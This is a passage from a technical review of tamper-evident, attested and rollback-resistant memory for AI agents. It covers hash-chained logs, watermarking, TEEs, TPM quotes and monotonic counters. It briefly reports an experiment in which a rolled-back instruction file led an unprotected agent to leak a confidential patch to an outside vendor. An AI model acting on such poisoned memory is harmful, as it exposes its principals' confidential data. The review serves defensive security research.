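| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain didn't detect changes to the last event because no later event followed it. The trees did detect them, but the test's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so no event was left in an unfinished batch, where only the chain would have protected it. Detecting forks required an outside commitment. A witnessed log could in principle also supply one, but the experiment didn't include any alternative to the blockchain.

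Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch and signing a transaction. The team used a test network to measure how much gas each publication used. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. At the prices they assumed for gas and Ethereum's currency, publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network attached to Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of history that an intruder could still rewrite. Batches of ten cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

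Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that chained logs on write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. Parties who use a blockchain must still know which account belongs to the recorder. Someone must also keep the events themselves, because if the operator loses them, the public digest proves only that a record existed.

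A more basic weakness is that actions that bypass the recorder are never logged, so tamper detection cannot reveal them. An auditor also cannot tell from the log alone whether the recorder skipped an event within a batch. The team proposes running the recording gateway in attested hardware so that outsiders can check that it runs the published program, but has not built this.

### Evidence that survives the log

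Logs can disappear, and someone who copies a memory store may also control any logs that come with it. In *MEMMARK*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to place evidence of origin in the agent's choices about what to write. Memory software can often store a fact in several acceptable ways, by varying which note it updates, which other fact it links to, or how it phrases the fact. MemMark prompts the model for four candidates, each with a weight, and uses a secret key to choose among them.

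A choice of wording can carry a hidden number. Suppose three wordings of the June entry have weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The software assigns them the positions 0–4, 5–7 and 8–9. It takes the hidden number, say 3, and adds a shift computed from the key and the context, say 4. The sum, 7, selects the second wording (sums above 9 wrap round to 0). To anyone without the key, the wordings appear about as often as their weights imply. The owner can subtract the shift from positions 5–7 and conclude that the hidden number was 1, 2 or 3. Over many choices, the owner can recover a 40-bit identifier.

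The team tested MemMark with two memory systems, A-MEM and Graphiti, and three language models. With the full log, the owner recovered all 40 bits. With half the log entries, recovery averaged 51 per cent, and with a tenth it fell to 8 per cent. Recovery from the memory store alone was also complete with the correct key, but only 15 per cent with a wrong one.

The word "alone" needs qualifying because each memory record also contains the data needed to replay the choice and a link to a signed summary of the session. The evidence survives the loss of an external log, but someone who strips this attached data from a stolen copy removes much of what the owner needs. The comparison with signed metadata also shows less than it appears to. That version scored zero because it contained no hidden identifier to recover, although its signatures could still be verified.

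Edits weakened the evidence, with average recovery on A-MEM falling from about 90 per cent at the mildest setting to 47 per cent at the strongest. Recovery stayed at 100 per cent when records were deleted, but the team counted only the records that survived. The watermark barely changed the average F1 score for question answering (a measure of overlap with the correct answers), which went from 0.2816 to 0.2804. That average combines a gain on A-MEM with a fall on Graphiti from 0.249 to 0.235. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a memory can pass verification without being true or safe. MemMark is best suited to showing whose system produced a leaked memory, and it can't replace a log as a record of what happened.

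### What registries list

A registry lets strangers look up a product, a model or an agent and check what its maker has published about it. Some registries are themselves append-only logs.

The IETF's SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) defines a general design for append-only logs. A supplier signs a statement about a product, such as a list of a program's components, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to a log, and returns a receipt proving that the log includes it. A customer can verify the supplier's signature and the receipt without contacting the supplier or the service. The receipt stops the supplier from later denying the statement or quietly withdrawing it, but doesn't prove that the statement is true.

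Model signing applies a similar idea to a model's files. The publisher computes a digest of each file and signs the list. With Sigstore, a widely used software signing service, the signature also goes into a public log, which the publisher can check for signatures it didn't make. Agent registries vary more, but they generally list the name, version, address and abilities of an agent or tool server, and some also list its keys.

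| Registry | What it lists | Does it follow changing memory? |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT transparency service | Signed statements about a product | Only if the operator registers each new memory root |
| Model-signing log | Signatures over a model's released files | No |
| Agent registry | Names, versions, addresses, abilities and sometimes keys | No |

These registries suit things that a publisher releases occasionally and many people use, whereas an agent's memory changes constantly and usually belongs to one user or company. A registry could still help by listing the key that signs an agent's memory roots and where those roots are published. An operator could also register the roots with a SCITT service, which would commit the operator to one history without revealing any entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues list a common transparency log for agents from different vendors as future work.

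### Permanent records and the right to erasure

An agent's memory may contain a customer's address, illness or complaint. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have such data erased, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure. Critics can fairly ask why a company should build a permanent record of data it may have to delete.

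An append-only log can handle deletions by recording them. In MemLineage, the software keeps the original leaf and adds a marker that names the deleted entry and the reason, so nobody can remove an entry without leaving a record. The marker doesn't erase the entry's text, but the company can delete that from its database and leave the tree intact, because the leaf is only a digest. A reason such as "customer's medical request" may itself disclose something private.

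Another reply is to put only digests in the log, but someone may still be able to guess the original text. A phone number has so few possible values that a computer can hash them all and find the match. MemLineage's leaves resist this because they include the signature, which an outsider can't reproduce without the private key. The Flight Recorder's event records contain a digest of the unencrypted event, so anyone who holds one can test guesses about a short or predictable event, even after the operator has destroyed the encryption key. Adding a long random value before hashing, and erasing it along with the text, would prevent this.

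The most ambitious way to allow deletion from an append-only log is to encrypt each entry and destroy its key on request. This makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, while digests of the encrypted text remain valid. *The Sovereign AI Horizontal Memory (SAIHM) Protocol* (Jackson, 2026), a draft that is not a standard, prescribes four steps. The owner destroys the entry's key, the protocol issues a deletion marker, the entry's identifier is added to a public blacklist, and the storage operator publishes a receipt on a blockchain. Software must check the blacklist at every retrieval.

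Jackson's method of making keys undermines his first step. The owner derives each entry's key from an identity key, a shared version key and a random number stored openly with the entry. The owner keeps the identity key for other entries, and the version key may also remain in use. Anyone who has both can recalculate the "destroyed" key. The Flight Recorder has a similar problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the key for its batch survives, and their formula allows the batch key to be recalculated from a master secret. Erasure works only if each entry, or each group of entries that the company will erase together, has an independent random key and no copy of that key survives.

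Some traces remain after a key is destroyed. Jackson's public receipts show the entry's identifier, its owner's identifier and the time, so an observer can learn that a particular owner deleted something on a particular day. Destroying the key also doesn't delete summaries that the agent wrote from the entry or reverse orders it placed because of the entry. An operator could destroy keys to hide its own misconduct, which is a good reason to log who requested each deletion.

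Whether destroying the key satisfies the GDPR is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. Zhang argues that a user who logs only for himself at home may fall outside the regulation, and that a legal duty to keep logs may override an erasure request.

### Logging duties in the EU

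The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise, which weakens the argument that the minimum would override a request for erasure.

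These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a European trade body for leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires tamper evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection or a blockchain, and Article 19 concerns how long providers keep the logs. A provider could therefore meet the specific duties in both articles with an ordinary log file that its administrators can edit. Many agents, probably including one that only buys valves, will have no duty under these articles.

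## The case for keeping memory in attested hardware

Signatures and logs both depend on the computer that produces them. If a vendor hosts the purchasing agent, the vendor controls the machine that encodes the entries, holds the signing keys and writes to the log. An administrator at the vendor could make the memory software sign "Buy valves from supplier C" with the manager's key, or drop the June entry before it reaches the log. Every signature would still verify and the log would still be consistent. Neither MemLineage nor PunkGo is designed to stop this administrator.

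Advocates of attested hardware argue that signatures and logs mean little without evidence from a layer below the software the operator controls. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, objects to an agent's self-signed records because "the witness is also the suspect." A signature identifies the key used to sign a record, but not the program that used it. If a processor from an outside manufacturer can report which program is running and withhold the key from every other program, the signature is also evidence of which program signed the record.

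Hardware can also protect memory while the agent is using it. Encryption protects files on disk and messages in transit, but the agent has to decrypt its notes to search them. On an ordinary machine, the administrator can then read or change them.

### What a TPM records

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and keeps a record of the software a computer has loaded. The record sits in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR while the machine is running. It can only extend the register:

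*P*ₙ = *H*(*P*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ)

Here *P*ₙ₋₁ is the old value, *m*ₙ is the digest of the next component, and *P*ₙ is the new value. The register works like a hash chain whose latest digest is kept in the chip, where the software cannot access it directly.

In a measured boot, each component measures the next one, recording its digest, before starting it. The firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who replaces the kernel cannot hide the change, because the boot loader measures the new kernel before running it. To get back to the expected value, the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to it, which is infeasible. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the result. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so the whole chain depends on that firmware being trustworthy.

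One register can cover hundreds of files, so the software also keeps a list of the individual digests. A verifier recalculates the register's value from the list and compares it with the value in the register, which exposes any alteration to the list. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a system for checking programs that use a TEE, shows a typical allocation of registers. Registers 0 to 7 cover the firmware and boot loader, 8 and 9 the kernel and its settings, 10 the files that Linux measures while running, and 11 the program that answers attestation requests.

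The TPM reports to an outsider by signing a digest of selected registers together with bytes that the caller supplies. This signed statement is called a quote. The verifier asks for those bytes to include a fresh random nonce, so the operator cannot reuse a quote from before an attack. *Peacock* (2026), a system for monitoring firmware, explains how the verifier knows the signature comes from a real chip. Each TPM has a certified endorsement key, but this key cannot sign quotes, so the TPM creates a separate attestation key. The verifier sends a secret that only the certified chip can decrypt, then requires a quote that includes the secret.

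A TPM does not protect software after it has loaded. An administrator can still read or change the working memory of a running agent.

### Confidential virtual machines

AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA are trusted execution environments (TEEs) that isolate an entire virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a hypervisor that can pause, copy or stop the virtual machine but sees only encrypted memory. If the hypervisor swaps a page of that memory or puts back an old one, the processor raises a fault. The customer must still trust AMD, the code inside the virtual machine, and whoever has physical possession of the hardware.

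Before a virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor computes a digest of its initial contents, called the launch measurement. On request, the processor signs a report containing that measurement with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture. Intel TDX also records the initial contents in a read-only register. It has four more registers that the virtual machine can extend while running, according to the Linux kernel's documentation page *sysfs devices virtual misc tdx guest*. Arm CCA protects virtual machines that it calls realms. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) consider Arm CCA promising but note that most of its uses with agents are research prototypes.

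A virtual machine loses its working memory when it shuts down, so the agent has to save its notes on an ordinary disk. Sealed storage encrypts them under a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and the measurement of the code requesting it. The same code on the same chip gets the same key and can read the notes after a restart, but altered memory software gets a different key and cannot read them. A software update also changes the measurement, so the operator must transfer the data to a new key first. If the processor fails, the key is lost, and the notes cannot be read unless the owner has arranged another way to recover them. Sealing does not show that a file is the newest one, so the operator can return a genuine older copy.

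### Who checks the evidence

The IETF's *RFC 9334* gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. The table applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The virtual machine that holds the memory |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The processor's manufacturer |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | The publisher of the memory software |
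| Verifier | Judges the evidence against a policy | The company's auditor |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The payment system that releases money for valves |

Under this division, the vendor that hosts the agent supplies evidence but does not judge it. The payment system receives only the auditor's result, so it does not need to parse registers or certificates.

### Memory changes after launch

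A launch measurement covers the code and configuration at start-up, but an agent's memory is useful because it changes afterwards. If the virtual machine starts on 1 March and runs until July, its launch measurement in July is the same whether the supplier file contains the June entry, lacks it, or names supplier C. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) accordingly treats a successful check as evidence that a system launched with the approved software.

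Engineers could put the memory in the launch image, but every new note would then require a restart and a new approved measurement. They could instead extend a run-time register with each note. Extensions cannot be undone, however, so a verifier would need the digest of every note since the last restart, including notes the agent has since deleted. The register's value also depends on the whole sequence of writes, so two agents with identical notes could report different values.

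A more practical method leaves the measurement to identify the memory software and has that software report the current memory digest. Both SEV-SNP and TDX reserve 64 bytes in each report for data that the virtual machine supplies. *Kettle* (2026), a system for attesting how software was built, puts a SHA-256 digest of a document in the leading 32 bytes and a nonce in the rest. The same layout works for memory:

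1. The auditor chooses a random 32-byte nonce, *n*, and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. The memory software puts the current state into its canonical encoding, *C*, and computes *h* = *H*(*C*).
3. It passes *h* ‖ *n*, which is exactly 64 bytes, to the processor.
4. The processor signs a report containing the launch measurement, its firmware version and those 64 bytes.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement against the publisher's approved value, and the firmware version against its own policy.
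6. The auditor checks that the last 32 bytes equal *n*, and compares *h* with the digest of the memory file that the vendor has handed over.

The digests differ if the agent's memory contains the June entry but the vendor's file does not. If *h* is the root of a Merkle tree instead, the vendor can prove that the file contains the June entry without disclosing the rest. A TPM quote can carry the same digest and nonce in its caller-supplied bytes.

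### What the verifier then knows

When these checks pass, the auditor knows that a genuine processor signed the report, provided nobody has stolen its signing key. The auditor also knows that the virtual machine started from the approved image and that something inside it supplied *h* after the auditor chose *n*.

The processor signs the 64 bytes without checking what they mean, so *h* can be trusted to describe the agent's memory only if someone has examined the memory software and confirmed that it hashes everything the agent will read. If the software hashes the notes but not the search index, the report gives no evidence about the index. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", because a processor will correctly measure an image that contains a backdoor.

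The report leaves several other things open:

- **Latest version.** The nonce shows that the report is new, but software that has just loaded the file from May will bind May's digest to today's nonce.
- **Later changes.** The agent may write another note a second after the report. An attacker may also have taken over the approved software since launch.
- **Truth and use.** As with a signed entry, the text may be false, and the model may not have received it or acted on it.

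### MemTrust: protecting the whole memory service

A manager's announcement, for example, passes through several programs before an agent can retrieve it from memory, and an administrator could read or alter it in any of them. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) divides memory systems into five layers and places each inside a trusted execution environment. The prototype mainly uses AMD's SEV-SNP.

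| Layer | Protection | Cost they give |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypts data before it leaves the TEE and checks it against a Merkle root or counter | 15–20% lower throughput for random access, under 8% for sequential access |
| Extraction and update | Receives messages and turns them into memories inside the TEE | 20–30% slower on a CPU, 5–15% on a protected GPU |
| Learning and evolution | Summarises notes inside the TEE and destroys a note's key to delete it | About 12% extra background work |
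| Retrieval | Adds decoy searches to obscure what the agent looks up | Two to three times the memory bandwidth |
| Governance | Checks access rules and keeps a chained audit log | Under a millisecond per rule check |

Users connect through a version of the web's TLS encryption that includes an attestation report in the opening exchange. The connection ends inside the TEE, so the vendor cannot show the user a report from an uncompromised machine and then use another to read the messages. The exchange adds 150 to 250 milliseconds to a new connection, but later requests reuse the session and run within 5 per cent of normal speed.

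MemTrust includes the access rules in the measurement. If an administrator secretly changes the rules to let another agent read the supplier file, the measurement changes and users' software will not connect. A legitimate rule change also changes the measurement, so someone must approve and publish the new measurement before the service can continue.

The reported overhead of less than 20 per cent does not cover the strongest privacy setting. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that running one decoy search beside each real one doubles the processing and halves the number of searches the system can handle. Destroying a note's key may also fail to delete the note, as in Jackson's protocol, because Zhou and colleagues describe their data keys as part of a derived hierarchy.

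Putting so much inside the TEE also means trusting the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, and the team's own roughly 20,000 lines of code. A separate, more privileged component holds the master keys, so an attacker who takes over the Python programs should not be able to steal the keys, but could presumably still use the programs to store false notes without changing the launch measurement. When the service calls a commercial language model outside the TEE, it replaces names with labels such as "[PERSON_1]", but the remaining text may still reveal who is involved. Support for TDX is future work.

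### Opal: hiding which memories the agent reads

Encryption does not hide which records an agent fetches. If the purchasing agent reads the same three records whenever supplier B raises its prices, the storage provider can learn something about the company's plans without decrypting the records. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) aims to hide this pattern as well as the contents.

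The system uses oblivious RAM, which stores encrypted blocks in a tree. Each request reads and rewrites a fixed number of blocks and moves the wanted one, so the provider cannot tell which block the software needed. The work per request grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. But agents often search by following links from person to meeting to email, and the number of steps would reveal something about the question.

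Opal does the work that varies with the question inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), which holds a small graph of people, dates, projects and the links between documents, but no document text. For the question "What did Alice say about the budget last Monday?", Opal uses the graph to select documents that involve Alice on that date. It then fetches 200 embeddings from the disk, ranks them, and fetches ten pieces of text. These numbers are the same for every question. Opal deletes expired records while handling blocks it has already fetched, so deletion causes no extra traffic.

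To detect old or altered storage, the TEE writes a rollback record after each request:

*R* = (*c*, *r*₁, *r*₂, MAC(*c*, *r*₁, *r*₂))

Here *c* is a counter, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the Merkle roots of the two stores, one for embeddings and one for text. The MAC (message authentication code) is like a signature but uses a secret key that both parties share. The user's device keeps the key and the counter. If the last record has *c* = 41, the device sends 42 with its next request, and the TEE accepts the request because 42 is exactly one higher. If the provider has restored the stores and record from request 30, the record's counter is too low, and the TEE stops before reading any memories.

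The design gives up some availability in return. Opal saves a sealed copy of its graph and other working data only when it removes a user from the TEE's memory. If a crash destroys later updates, Opal halts that user's store instead of continuing from the old copy. A user with several devices must also synchronise the counter between them without relying on the provider, which could otherwise replay an old counter along with an old record.

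Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal on Intel TDX machines with a synthetic year of one person's emails, messages, meetings and documents. They compared it with the same search over unencrypted storage, and with a design that loads the user's whole encrypted store into the TEE for every request. Google uses the second design for private memory, and its team confirmed that the version tested was a reasonable implementation.

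| Measure | Unencrypted | Whole store loaded | Opal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 2.02 s | 4.56 s | 2.27 s |
| Time to add a memory | About 0.36 s | 6.53 s | 0.48 s |
| Users per TEE | Not given | 89 | 2,952 |
| Yearly infrastructure for a million users | Not given | $32.07 million | $1.72 million |

Opal took about 12 per cent longer than unprotected storage to answer a question. Calls to the language model took 1.66 of the 2.27 seconds. Including the cost of running the models, the yearly totals were $3.68 million for Opal and $34.03 million for the alternative.

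Opal retrieved text containing the correct answer for 57.3 per cent of questions, 13 percentage points more than a search by embeddings alone. Graphiti, an unprotected memory system, reached 52.2 per cent. Opal's privacy protections did not noticeably reduce accuracy in this test, but deleting memories after about one year to limit storage lowered the score from 56.2 to 51.7 per cent over three simulated years. The security proof assumes that nobody has broken into the TEE. A major AI provider is considering the design for a service with millions of users.

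### Omega: attesting the model and tools too

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its memory, so Omega, the system presented in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), gives each agent an attested identity. This identity combines digests of the agent's code, language model, adapters, tools and policies with measurements of the platform. Omega runs many agents inside one SEV-SNP virtual machine and uses an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can also encrypt and attest its work.

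Measuring everything for every action would be too slow. Attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, or about 25 seconds in all. Omega splits the process in two:

1. At first use, the user sends a nonce. Omega places the nonce, the digest of the GPU's own report and the digest of a new public key in the caller-supplied field of the processor's report. The user checks the reports and uses that key to set up an encrypted connection.
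2. For each later request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce. This takes about 200 milliseconds.

For long-term memory, Omega keeps an encrypted log for each application and gives every entry a number from a trusted counter. But Bodea and colleagues do not list a digest of this log among the components of the per-request report. A user can therefore check which model and adapter produced an order for valves, but not which version of the supplier file the agent had. Adding the log's latest digest to the report would let the user check that too.

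Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with an automated prover and proved that a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega system, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works. In tests on web tasks, each turn took 5 to 20 per cent less time on Omega than with a separate confidential virtual machine for every agent. It took 7 per cent longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than with ordinary containers, a lighter form of isolation.

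The prototype lacks the hardware privilege levels that should separate agents from the software supervising them, and the team tested it without measured boot. The experiments therefore do not yet show that a compromised agent could not interfere with the measurements. The team estimates that adding the privilege levels would increase running time by at most 0.03 per cent.

### An experiment with a software TPM

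Sokolov tested the binding step itself in a small experiment on a software emulation of a TPM. The data was an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. He put the digest of the outcome and a fresh nonce into the caller-supplied bytes of a quote. Register 3 held a digest standing for the language model. A simple checking program then judged four cases:

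| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested |
| The quote from the attested case, replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with the quote from the attested case | Rejected |

In the contested case, the package still showed a properly authorised action, and only the quote revealed that the model's measurement had changed. Sokolov attaches five caveats:

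1. An emulated TPM demonstrates the protocol but provides no hardware guarantee.
2. The checking program was a minimal substitute for a real verifier and did not examine the manufacturer's endorsements.
3. The evidence package was synthetic.
4. The match between his verdicts and the terms in draft internet standards was provisional.
5. Each verdict had only one test. The expired case involved an old nonce but no lapsed certificate, and the contested case changed a stand-in digest without measuring an actual model.

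He also notes that an auditor may be unable to reproduce an agent's output by rerunning the model, because language models often choose words at random. Memory is easier to check in this respect, since anyone with a copy of the file can recompute its digest.

Sokolov addressed the second caveat in a follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), by sending quotes to Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier. Veraison accepted a good quote and rejected both a swapped outcome and a signature with one altered byte, but it also accepted a replayed quote. The TPM scheme being tested returned the session's nonce in the result without comparing it with the nonce in the quote, so the result looked fresh. The source code of Veraison's other TPM scheme had the same omission, but its schemes for SEV-SNP and Arm CCA compared the two nonces. Sokolov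 reported the fault and showed that a one-line change and an added policy rule fixed it. Sending a nonce therefore protects an operator against replay only if the verifier checks it.

The follow-up put the outcome's digest in a register instead of in the caller-supplied bytes. The verifier then had to know the register's expected value in advance, which would be impractical for a memory file that changes several times a day.

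### What is mature and what is missing

Forough and colleagues consider several hardware mechanisms mature enough for specific uses, but find no established system that protects an agent end to end. The evidence is strongest for keeping prompts and model weights private while a model computes an answer. They cite benchmarks in which confidential computing on GPUs reduced throughput by only 4 to 8 per cent.

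Persistent memory is much less developed. The survey compares seven representative systems, including Omega but not MemTrust or Opal. Only CAEC fully protects the confidentiality of memory. It lets Arm CCA realms share memory after they have attested to each other. Agents in different SEV-SNP virtual machines cannot share protected memory directly without hardware changes, because SEV-SNP encrypts each machine under a separate key. None of the seven systems fully ensures that evidence and results are current.

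Forough and colleagues also report that no deployed confidential-computing framework protects long-term vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings. They propose a store that runs inside a TEE and requires attestation before each retrieval. Opal already provides much of this for one person's memories. A store for a whole company would also need to control which employees' agents may read each entry, and to show where each result came from.

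Another problem is that no standard method lets the company verify a whole chain of agents. The company may attest its purchasing agent, which attests a price-comparison agent, which calls a supplier's tool. Current methods let each party check only the next. Even if every program in the chain is genuine, attestation cannot show that the final order is within what the manager authorised. The survey also lists other open problems: leaks through timing and memory-access patterns, performance with the largest models, and the lack of an agreed form of evidence for regulators.

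## The case for checking that memory is the latest version

An attested machine can run exactly the approved software and still load the outdated supplier file from May, which names only supplier A. Advocates of freshness checks say old but genuine state is the neglected danger, because most safeguards check files for faults and this file has none.

A rollback does the most harm when the lost update withdrew something. Restoring the May file gives supplier A back the approval it lost in June. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives an example from the messaging app Signal. Signal's recovery service lets users retrieve a secret key with a short PIN, and it counts wrong guesses so that it can limit them. A cloud provider that restored an old count after every few guesses could eventually try every PIN. The language model can't be relied on to prevent harm from a rollback. When Jin and colleagues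 restored an old instruction file that approved an outside vendor, the unprotected agent sent that vendor a confidential patch in all ten trials.

### Why an old file passes local checks

A memory file signed in May still verifies in July, and a sealed copy of it still decrypts, so neither check shows whether the file is the latest version. A pin, which is a stored digest of an approved file or tool description, exposes a change, but an attacker who restores the whole disk to an earlier state also restores the old pin. According to *CRISP* (2024), a design for protected cloud storage, the protected file systems in two toolkits for TEE programs are vulnerable to rollback because they keep integrity data in the file system itself.

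In each case, the reference that should reveal the rollback is in the same storage that the attacker rolls back. A TEE doesn't solve this on its own, because it protects a program's state only while the program is running (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, *TEE Is Not a Healer*). The remedy is to keep a small reference outside that storage, in a form that can only move forward, such as Opal's counter on the user's device. Most other designs try to avoid relying on the user's device, and they differ mainly in where they keep the reference and what happens when a machine crashes.

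### Counters in hardware

A monotonic counter is a number stored in hardware that software can raise but never lower. Each time the memory software saves the supplier file, it raises the counter and seals the new value into the file. If the file from May contains the value 1 and the counter is at 3, the software does not load the file.

Ordinary hardware provides poor counters. According to *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, the TPM specification requires chips to support only one counter increment every five seconds. Software could use the chip's general-purpose permanent memory instead, but the specification requires only 1,280 bytes of it. That memory lasts for about 100,000 writes, so a program that wrote to it once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours.

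Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, has also offered counters. Angel and colleagues report that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the counters could wear out in a few days. Removing a battery from the computer or reinstalling the TEE's software often reset them. According to Intel's support note *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in 2021, the SGX toolkit for Linux lacks the counter functions, and some cloud companies use the TPM for counters instead. Both kinds of counter are tied to one machine, so a company that moves its agent to another machine can't move the count with it.

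A crash at the wrong moment can also lock out the owner. If the power fails after the software raises the counter to 4 but before it saves the new file, the newest file on the disk still has the value 3, and the software will never accept it. Letting the software repeat the interrupted step would solve this, but an attacker could then cause a crash on purpose and supply a different input the second time. Strackx and Piessens's *Ariadne* therefore treats surviving crashes and rejecting old state as parts of the same problem. Security researchers call the combined property state continuity.

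### A trusted log and a replayable history

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed a small trusted log, A2M, in place of a bare counter. The log gives each new value *x*ₖ the next number *k* and a digest that covers everything before it:

*d*ₖ = *H*(*k* ‖ *x*ₖ ‖ *d*ₖ₋₁)

The host can append values and discard old ones, but it has no command to replace one. To get the latest entry, a reader sends a nonce, and A2M signs a reply containing the nonce, the last number, the last value and its digest. If the supplier file's history is in such a log, a storage server can't show the auditor three entries and pass off a one-entry history as current to the purchasing agent, because both would ask A2M for the end of the log. The server could still refuse to answer.

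Preventing such forks also lets groups of servers tolerate more faulty members. A group that must agree on one history normally works only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty or dishonest, but with A2M the limit rises to just under half. In a test with a networked file system, the protocol with this higher limit was about 4 per cent slower than the ordinary one. A2M's protection depends on where it runs. Inside the host's own virtualisation software, it can resist an intruder who has taken over the application, but resisting the host's owner requires a separate trusted operator or tamper-resistant hardware. Chun and colleagues tested only a software version.

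Memoir, from 2011, tackles the crash problem. It stores a digest of the whole sequence of requests in the TPM's permanent memory:

*s*ₙ = *H*(*s*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the latest request. Memoir updates the digest before it runs the request. If the machine then crashes, the operator supplies the last saved state and the interrupted request, and Memoir checks that together they produce the stored digest before running the request again. A different request would produce a different digest, so an attacker gains nothing by causing the crash. If Memoir updated the digest after running the request, an attacker could guess a password, wait for as long as a correct answer takes, and cut the power before the program recorded a failure.

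Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request. A variant that rarely writes to the permanent memory reduces this by 17 milliseconds but needs a backup power supply. AI agents face a larger difficulty, because repeating a request is safe only if it gives the same result each time. A language model may produce different words on a second run, and a supplier's website may show a different price. The software would have to record every model output and tool result and reuse them when repeating a request.

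### From one machine to a group

Memoir also depends on a single chip, and if that chip fails, nobody can resume the program. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) instead uses several machines that help one another detect old state. An attacker can defeat it only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. *ROTE* also performed significantly better than earlier designs based on a machine's own permanent memory. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which the software of a service's users jointly detects rollbacks and forks.

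Cloud companies regularly replace their machines, but ROTE has no procedure for changing the members of the group. Nimble, from 2023, adds one. Its trusted programs, called endorsers, each run in a TEE and hold the newest link of a hash chain in working memory, while ordinary cloud storage keeps the whole chain. An endorser can add a link or sign the newest one together with a reader's nonce, but it has no command for returning to an earlier link.

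A reply from Nimble counts only if a majority of the endorsers have signed it. Any two majorities share at least one endorser, and that endorser will not sign two different entries for the same position, so the provider cannot show the auditor one history and the agent another. A transparency log with witnesses gives similar protection, but Nimble's reader asks for the latest entry before acting, so it doesn't have to detect a fork afterwards.

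An endorser that crashes loses its key and its memory and can never return, so no one can restart it with old data. To replace endorsers, the provider has a majority of the current ones sign their final state and erase their keys. The new ones begin work only after checking those signatures. Nimble can't serve requests during this change, an interruption that lasted 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million. If a majority crash before the provider can replace them, Nimble stops until its customers agree on a saved copy to restart from.

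Adding an entry took about 3 milliseconds when Nimble kept the chain in memory and 30 to 40 when it used Microsoft's replicated cloud storage. That is slow for a busy file system, so in one test Angel and colleagues recorded only every hundredth operation, which left a window of tens of milliseconds in which a rollback would go unnoticed. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a rival system that protects whole disks, was 208 times faster than Nimble on a file-system benchmark when Nimble recorded every operation. An agent that records one change per query adds entries far less often, and a language model already takes seconds to answer.

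### Continuity for an agent

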